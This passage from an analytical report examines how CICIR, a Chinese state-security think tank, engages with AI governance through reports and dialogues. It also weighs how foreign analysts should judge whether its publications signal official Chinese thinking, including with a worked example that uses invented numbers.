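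WAICO also has a different purpose from Li's red lines. According to the chair's statement, its main aim is to help countries of the Global South catch up in AI. The statement mentions no power to test a model or halt a project. WAICO's leadership and internal rules were still unsettled after the signing. Li's article does not mention WAICO, although China had proposed it a year before it was founded.

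### The joint report of 2024

In November 2024, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, CICIR and 13 other Chinese bodies launched a report that is more cautious than Li's article. It surveys existing rules and sets out ten issues, ranging from national sovereignty and industrial development to false content, product liability, copyright and emotional attachment to machines. It recommends a governing body for AI under the UN and a common framework for assessing security risks that takes account of developing countries' interests.

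They also want the major powers to set up emergency contacts with each other. This may be their most practical idea, because two governments could do it without waiting for a treaty. Li writes about emergency response in general but does not propose a direct line between rivals.

The report leaves out military AI on the grounds that it belongs to a separate international process, whereas Li includes autonomous weapons. It touches on loss of control in a passage about ethics, which mentions rules to keep AI from harming human life, but it proposes no red lines or halt to research. Much of the wording follows the 2023 Initiative, including its list of terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals who might misuse AI. The report does not identify who wrote which part, so the text cannot be credited to CICIR alone. For the same reason, the differences between the report and Li's article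 are not evidence that the institute changed its position between 2024 and 2026.

### Forums and dialogues

CICIR's researchers also discuss AI rules in person, but these meetings have produced few written records. On 14 January 2026, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University brought together nearly 30 experts, including some from CICIR and the National Defense University. The CISS notice (2026) lists sessions on global security governance, military AI, misuse by terrorists and criminals, and international rules, with red lines and arms control among the topics. It mentions no joint document and does not record what anyone from CICIR said.

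Tsinghua held a seminar on military AI on 1 July, with CICIR and the UN's disarmament research institute among the participants. CISS (2026) lists a Li Yan among those who opened the session on warfare and deterrence but gives no employer, so it is unclear whether she is CICIR's AI specialist. The published result was again a summary of topics. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution, not CICIR, host the US–China dialogue that deals most directly with AI. At its fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, the two sides worked on the terminology of "loss of control", according to CISS (2026).

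CICIR has a longer record of organising talks on cyber security. It co-hosted the ninth Sino-European Cyber Dialogue in Berlin in October 2021 with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). HCSS (2021) reports that more than 50 academics and officials attended and briefed each other on subjects including AI. They identified areas for possible cooperation but announced no agreement. The European talks have continued, and Wang (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs*, thanked CICIR for helping to arrange a meeting in November 2025.

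CICIR also helps run a group of Chinese and European lawyers who study how international law applies in cyberspace. The group has produced a public text, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Report on the Third Meeting of the Sino-European Expert Working Group* (2023). The group held its fifth meeting in Suzhou in October 2025, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025).

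The American counterpart was a track 1.5 dialogue with Washington-based CSIS. The two institutes' joint statement, quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, dates the first meeting to 2009, while CSIS (2011) dates the launch to 2010. Officials participated heavily. At the fourth round, held at CICIR's headquarters in May 2011, the American side included officials from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, and the Chinese side included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the army and the police ministry.

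The dialogue's main written product was that joint statement, issued after six formal meetings, which listed the points on which the two sides broadly agreed and those they had not resolved. The institutes claimed that their agreements had directly promoted cooperation between the two countries, but they were judging their own work. Lemos (2012) reported in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* that participants in the June 2012 round thought limits on cyber-weapons would serve both countries. They reached no agreement on espionage, and Segal, who was there, found that mistrust was high.

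The last publicly recorded round of the series seems to be that of November 2017, which also shows how a limit agreed between the two governments can weaken. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed that neither country would hack the other's private companies for commercial gain. Security companies reported that commercial hacking from China fell for a time. By 2017 Chinese operators appeared to be targeting technology with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. At the meeting the American side warned of "backsliding", and Segal heard no Chinese response.

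## How foreign analysts read the institute's work

Li Yan's proposals would matter much more to foreign governments if they showed what Chinese officials were thinking. Analysts disagree about whether CICIR's work does that. Some treat it as evidence of the leadership's views, and others as part of an intelligence operation. Sceptics think the institute has lost influence, or that Chinese think tanks now mostly repeat policy.

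### A view into the leadership

On its translation site, Interpret: China, CSIS describes CICIR as a top think tank with "significant influence on state and Party leadership thinking about foreign policy". If that is right, foreign readers can learn from CICIR's publications which ideas Chinese leaders are hearing.

The best evidence for this view comes from Shambaugh's *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, the 2002 article in which he also called CICIR a "Soviet-style intelligence organ". He describes the journals of Chinese foreign policy institutes as "early warning indicators" of policies to come. In 2000 the Chinese government published a defence white paper that many analysts found surprisingly harsh on the United States. Shambaugh points out that civilian and military institutes had printed the specific criticisms in their journals over the previous year, though he does not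 say whether CICIR's journal was one of them. Complaints about American "hegemony" were routine in such journals, so a match on specific points is better evidence than a hostile tone, which alone would have predicted little.

CICIR may also benefit from the standing of its ministry. In *Assessing the Foreign Policy Influence of the Ministry of State Security*, Mattis (2011) argued that an intelligence service influences policy through the quality of its reports and the political weight of its chief. He found that several ministers of state security had little such weight. Chen Yixin, the minister when Greitens wrote in 2025, had been a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s, so he probably has a better chance than those ministers of getting papers read.

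Chinese leaders can read a paper and reject it. They write comments, called *pishi* (批示), on the reports they receive, and MERICS describes think tanks competing for these comments. Outsiders normally cannot see the comments, so they don't know which of CICIR's papers officials valued.

### A platform for intelligence work

Because of CICIR's tie to the MSS, other analysts see its foreign contacts as a way to collect information and influence foreigners. An Open Source Center profile repeats a story from *Intelligence Online*, a Paris newsletter, about three CICIR researchers who went to Kyiv and Lviv to gather social and political information on Ukraine and Georgia. The profile dates the trip to October 2007 but cites a March 2007 issue of the newsletter, so one of the dates must be wrong. Ordinary researchers also ask people about their country's politics when they travel abroad.

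Shambaugh gave a talk at a research centre of the Xinhua news agency. When he visited an institute with ties to the army and the MSS the next day, its staff already had a full typed record of the talk, stamped "internal reference, carefully protect". Neither body was CICIR, but anyone who speaks at CICIR about AI should expect their remarks to be shared in a similar way.

Joske (2023), in *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, told a US congressional commission that the MSS and the army run several bodies staffed by undercover officers. These bodies look like organisations for "united front" work, the party's effort to win over people outside it. Joske did not name CICIR in that testimony, but his 2022 book identifies it with the ministry's 11th Bureau, as does the book by Mattis and Matthew Brazil. A review of Joske's book in the Hamiltonian Journal lists CICIR among the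 main fronts he exposes.

John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told The Washington Times that CICIR gives foreign academics and journalists off-the-record insights to shape how they see Chinese policy. As an example, the newspaper cited remarks that Yang Mingjie, then a vice president of CICIR and now its president, made to US embassy officials in December 2009. He said that significant American nuclear cuts would pressure China to be more open about its own nuclear buildup and influence it to slow or stop modernising its weapons. Analysts quoted in the article thought such remarks would probably encourage the Obama administration to make cuts. Yang may also have believed what he said, but the cable recording his remarks does not show whether he did.

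Joske's best-known claim about influence is that the MSS used a different think tank, the China Reform Forum, to persuade Americans that China sought only a "peaceful rise". Ku (2023), in *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, accepts that the ministry had penetrated almost every kind of high-level exchange, but doubts that this changed American policy. China's conduct in the early 2000s was fairly consistent with a peaceful rise, and American officials, busy with Iraq and Afghanistan, had their own reasons to believe in it. Ku still advises readers to apply an "MSS discount" to most of what Chinese contacts tell them.

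CICIR's intelligence ties are a better reason to discount what its staff tell foreigners than what they tell their own leaders. They have less reason to mislead those leaders, although they may tell them what they want to hear. Their statements to foreigners can still be true. Larry Wortzel, a former US military intelligence officer, told The Washington Times that CICIR's people avoided internal matters but gave very good background on the reasons for party decisions.

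### Less influence and more repetition

Shambaugh is also the main source for the view that CICIR has declined. He wrote that its influence began to wane in the mid-1990s, as senior analysts retired or died without adequate replacements and the Foreign Ministry came to dominate foreign policy. CICIR had lacked a powerful patron since Li Peng, a former premier. Some of its best analysts had left, including Yan Xuetong and Chu Shulong, and Shambaugh reported that many others were desperate to leave. He still credited CICIR with a large staff, several sources of intelligence and the ability to produce analysis very quickly.

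The decline was not typical of the field. Glaser and Saunders found in a companion article, *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, that think tank analysts had gained influence overall, though they faced new competition from writers outside the institutes. All this evidence is more than twenty years old, so it cannot show where CICIR stands under Xi.

MERICS argues that in the Xi years, Chinese think tanks lose their independence by being close to power. Since 2013 the party has pressed them to support official policy and promote its messages abroad. At a seminar in October 2023, Chinese think tank experts complained about needing approval to travel or meet foreigners, and about having to promote official messages that did not convince foreign audiences. Foreign readers would do better to read the policy itself than a CICIR article that only repeats it. But MERICS also thinks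 that official think tanks may allow frank debate internally, so a cautious journal article doesn't mean that the author's internal reports are equally cautious.

Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, argues that Chinese experts do more than echo the leadership. She finds that their influence depends on how close they are to the state and how clearly officials signal that they want advice. After the leadership asked think tanks for more input in 2015, local government institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong helped shape Beijing's growing emphasis on reforming global economic governance. University scholars lost much of their freedom after 2016, but some with strong official ties still had influence.

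By Mokry's account, an institute as close to the state as CICIR should be well placed when officials want advice on AI, though her article does not discuss CICIR. She traces ideas from experts' writing into official speeches, but this does not prove that the experts influenced the officials, because both may have taken an idea from the same earlier source.

Little of this debate concerns AI. The translations that CSIS lists under CICIR and its journal cover subjects such as Venezuela, the war in Ukraine, German politics and American farm aid to Africa, but not AI. The European analysts Bachulska, Leonard and Oertel are an exception, as they discuss the 2021 text in which CICIR's research centre called AI a "new frontier". No foreign study seems to have checked whether CICIR's writing on AI precedes or follows official policy.

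### What makes a text a signal

A CICIR text is evidence of official thinking only if it would have been less likely to appear had officials thought something else. The author matters, because a department head who advises the government is better placed to know official views than an outside contributor. The audience matters too, because people write differently for their superiors than for foreigners. A text published before a policy may have helped shape it or revealed its direction, while one published afterwards may only explain it. A text that departs from the official line at least contains something readers could not have found on a ministry's website.

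A CICIR researcher's remark may reveal little about officials' views if researchers often say the same thing anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks officials are equally likely to hold a certain view or not. A remark supporting that view has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if officials hold it and a 60 per cent chance if they don't. In 200 cases, split evenly, the remark would appear 90 times when officials hold the view and 60 times when they don't. Officials would therefore hold the view in 90 of the 150 cases where the remark appears, so seeing it should raise the reader's estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent.

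| Invented case | Chance of the remark if officials hold the view | Chance if they do not | Reader's estimate, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine remark | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Remark that breaks with the official line | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Same remark, when officials sometimes plant dissent | 30% | 20% | 60% |

A remark can therefore be strong evidence even if it is rare. The last row comes from a warning in MERICS's study that a Chinese expert who departs from the official line may be showing courage, but that officials may also tolerate the dissent because it is useful, or may have arranged it. If officials often do either, a dissenting remark is no stronger evidence than a routine one.

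Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. A second routine remark would raise the reader's estimate from 60 to 69 per cent if the two researchers made their remarks independently, but would leave it at 60 if both were copying the same speech.

### The internal report of spring 2020

CICIR's report on hostility to China after the coronavirus outbreak does well when judged by its author and audience. Reuters (2020) first reported on it on 4 May, in *Internal Chinese report warns Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus*. Lee credits the *South China Morning Post* with the exclusive, but the sentence he quotes opens the Reuters story, so the *Post* had probably reprinted it.

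According to Reuters' sources, the MSS presented the report to Xi and other leaders in early April. The version of the Reuters story printed by Marianas Variety, a Pacific newspaper, names CICIR as the report's author. CICIR concluded that global hostility to China was at its highest since the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and warned that, in the worst case, China needed to be ready for armed confrontation with the United States. Another version of the story, *Beijing faces Tiananmen-like global backlash over virus*, makes clear that Reuters had not seen the report. The agency relied on people who knew the findings and declined to be named. The public therefore has a secondhand account of a few conclusions, without the reasoning behind them.

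If the sources were right, CICIR's work still reached China's top leader through the ministry in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a simple decline since the 1990s. The report is weaker evidence of what Xi believed. Government analysts are expected to describe the worst case, so the warning about armed conflict resembles the routine remark in the invented example. The people who spoke to Reuters also chose which findings to pass on, and their motives are unknown. None of the findings they described concerned AI, so the episode is evidence of CICIR's access to leaders but not of what it tells them about the technology.

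### "New frontier" in 2021 and 2023

On 16 November 2023, the MSS published a warning about AI on its WeChat account. *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), an English-language report in the state newspaper Global Times, describes AI security as a "new frontier in national security". CICIR's centre had called AI a "new frontier" more than two years before the warning, so a reader could conclude that CICIR came up with the idea and its ministry adopted it.

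The shared phrase is weak evidence for that. It appears in the newspaper's introduction, not in a quotation from the ministry, and Cai describes the same warning without using the phrase in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. An English-language editor may have introduced some of the similarity.

CICIR and the ministry also had the same reason to treat AI as a security matter. CICIR's centre exists to develop Xi's doctrine of holistic national security, and Greitens quotes a post in which the ministry called its WeChat account "an important platform" for promoting that doctrine. Both would probably have described AI as a new field of security even if neither had read the other's work.

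The ministry also had more immediate reasons to write about AI in November 2023. It pointed to the rapid progress of ChatGPT and similar systems that year. Its minister had written in September that AI brought new uncertainties for security, and China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October. Xi and President Biden had met in San Francisco the day before the warning and, according to the Chinese statement, pledged to cooperate on AI governance. The two-year gap may not mean much either, since the ministry only opened its WeChat account in July 2023 and could have held the same view in 2021 without telling the public.

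In 2023 the ministry warned of data theft, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data an AI system learns from). It also expected AI to affect jobs and, through them, economic, social and even political security. It called for clearer laws and technological cooperation with other countries.

A second warning, on 16 July 2025, focused more on foreign enemies. According to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025), the ministry accused hostile foreign forces of using deepfakes to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic. It also accused Western countries of running large numbers of online accounts to inflame disputes over gender and labour. As an example of a data leak, it cited a software fault that let some users of a foreign AI model see other users' names and payment addresses. The ministry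 thought foreign spies could use these details for recruitment.

These concerns fit the focus on political security that Greitens finds at the core of Xi's doctrine. Li Yan also worries about deepfakes and the manipulation of opinion. But as reported by the Global Times, neither of the ministry's warnings mentions AI escaping human control or a compulsory halt to research, so the ministry's public statements do not support the idea that Li's red lines came from the ministry.

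### Li's call for cooperation and the May 2026 agreement

Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open talks on AI between their governments. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) record the agreement in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, in the introduction to a collection from Tsinghua University. Li's article on global AI governance, which advises beginning with small practical steps, came out in June, so it cannot count as a forecast of the talks or an early sign of warmer relations on AI.

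She may have written some or all of it before the meeting, because journals take time to print articles. She mentions the US Department of War's action against Anthropic in 2026, so she was still working on the text that year, but this does not show whether she finished it before May.

Even an earlier draft would not prove much, because by 2026 a Chinese expert who recommended cooperation on AI was repeating an established official position. In the same collection, Xiao Qian, who works at a university centre at Tsinghua and not at CICIR, calls for expert dialogues on AI risks, better communication about serious incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. She wrote her essay before Trump's visit. Her colleague Sun Chenghao recalls that the two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI after their leaders met in Busan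 in 2025.

Li's article is more interesting where it departs from official texts, especially in her demand for a compulsory halt to dangerous research. The demand could be her own opinion, or an idea that officials wanted to test without committing themselves. Shambaugh notes that the Chinese government has used expert meetings to float proposals and see how foreigners react. If a later official text made the same demand, that would be evidence that she had anticipated policy. The statements from the Shanghai conference in July 2026 did not include it.

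### Two common mistakes

Readers sometimes credit CICIR with every article in its journal. This mistake is easy to make on the CSIS site, which lists CICIR as the "original source" of all six articles in the 2026 set on Venezuela. Only two of the contributors, Zhao Hongtu and Yang Shouguo, work at CICIR. Xu Shuai of the army's National Defense University wrote the detailed account of how American forces captured President Maduro, and Zha Daojiong of Peking University expressed the doubts about Venezuela's importance to the oil market. CSIS names each author's employer in its summaries.

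The mistake could have serious consequences on other subjects. The journal also published an article by Zuo Xiying of Renmin University, who argued that America's response to the invasion of Ukraine had produced "a powerful deterrent effect" on China over Taiwan. An analyst who attributed this view to the Ministry of State Security's think tank might tell a foreign government that Chinese intelligence considered American deterrence effective. The article's publication shows only that the journal's editors thought the argument worth printing.

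The other mistake is to treat English commentary as if it were an internal report. Li's essay on the Genesis Mission and the 2020 report on hostility to China both came from CICIR, but she wrote the essay for foreign readers of a website, while the report went to Xi. MERICS advises some caution with Chinese texts too, but considers messages in foreign languages or on foreign platforms more likely to be deliberately curated. For example, Li's false statement in the English essay that Trump's order admits to lagging behind China is not evidence that anyone told Chinese leaders the same thing.
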